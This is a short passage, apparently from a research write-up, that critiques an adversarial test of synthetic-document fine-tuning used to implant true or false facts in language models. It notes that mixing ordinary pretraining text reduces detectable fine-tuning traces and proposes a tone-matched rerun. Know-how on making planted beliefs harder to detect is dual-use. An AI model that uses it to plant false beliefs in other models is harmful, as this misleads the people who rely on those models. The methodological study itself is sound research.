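Minder and colleagues found that mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, although in some cases it made the model learn the intended content less well. Slocum and colleagues used such a mixture for their 70B models but, to save computation, left it out for the 8B model in the adversarial test. A constant shift can't explain that test's results, because all the statements went through the same model, but traces tied to particular subjects could explain them if the documents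 for true and false facts differed in tone. Repeating the test with ordinary text in the mixture and documents matched for tone would show how much of the separation remains.
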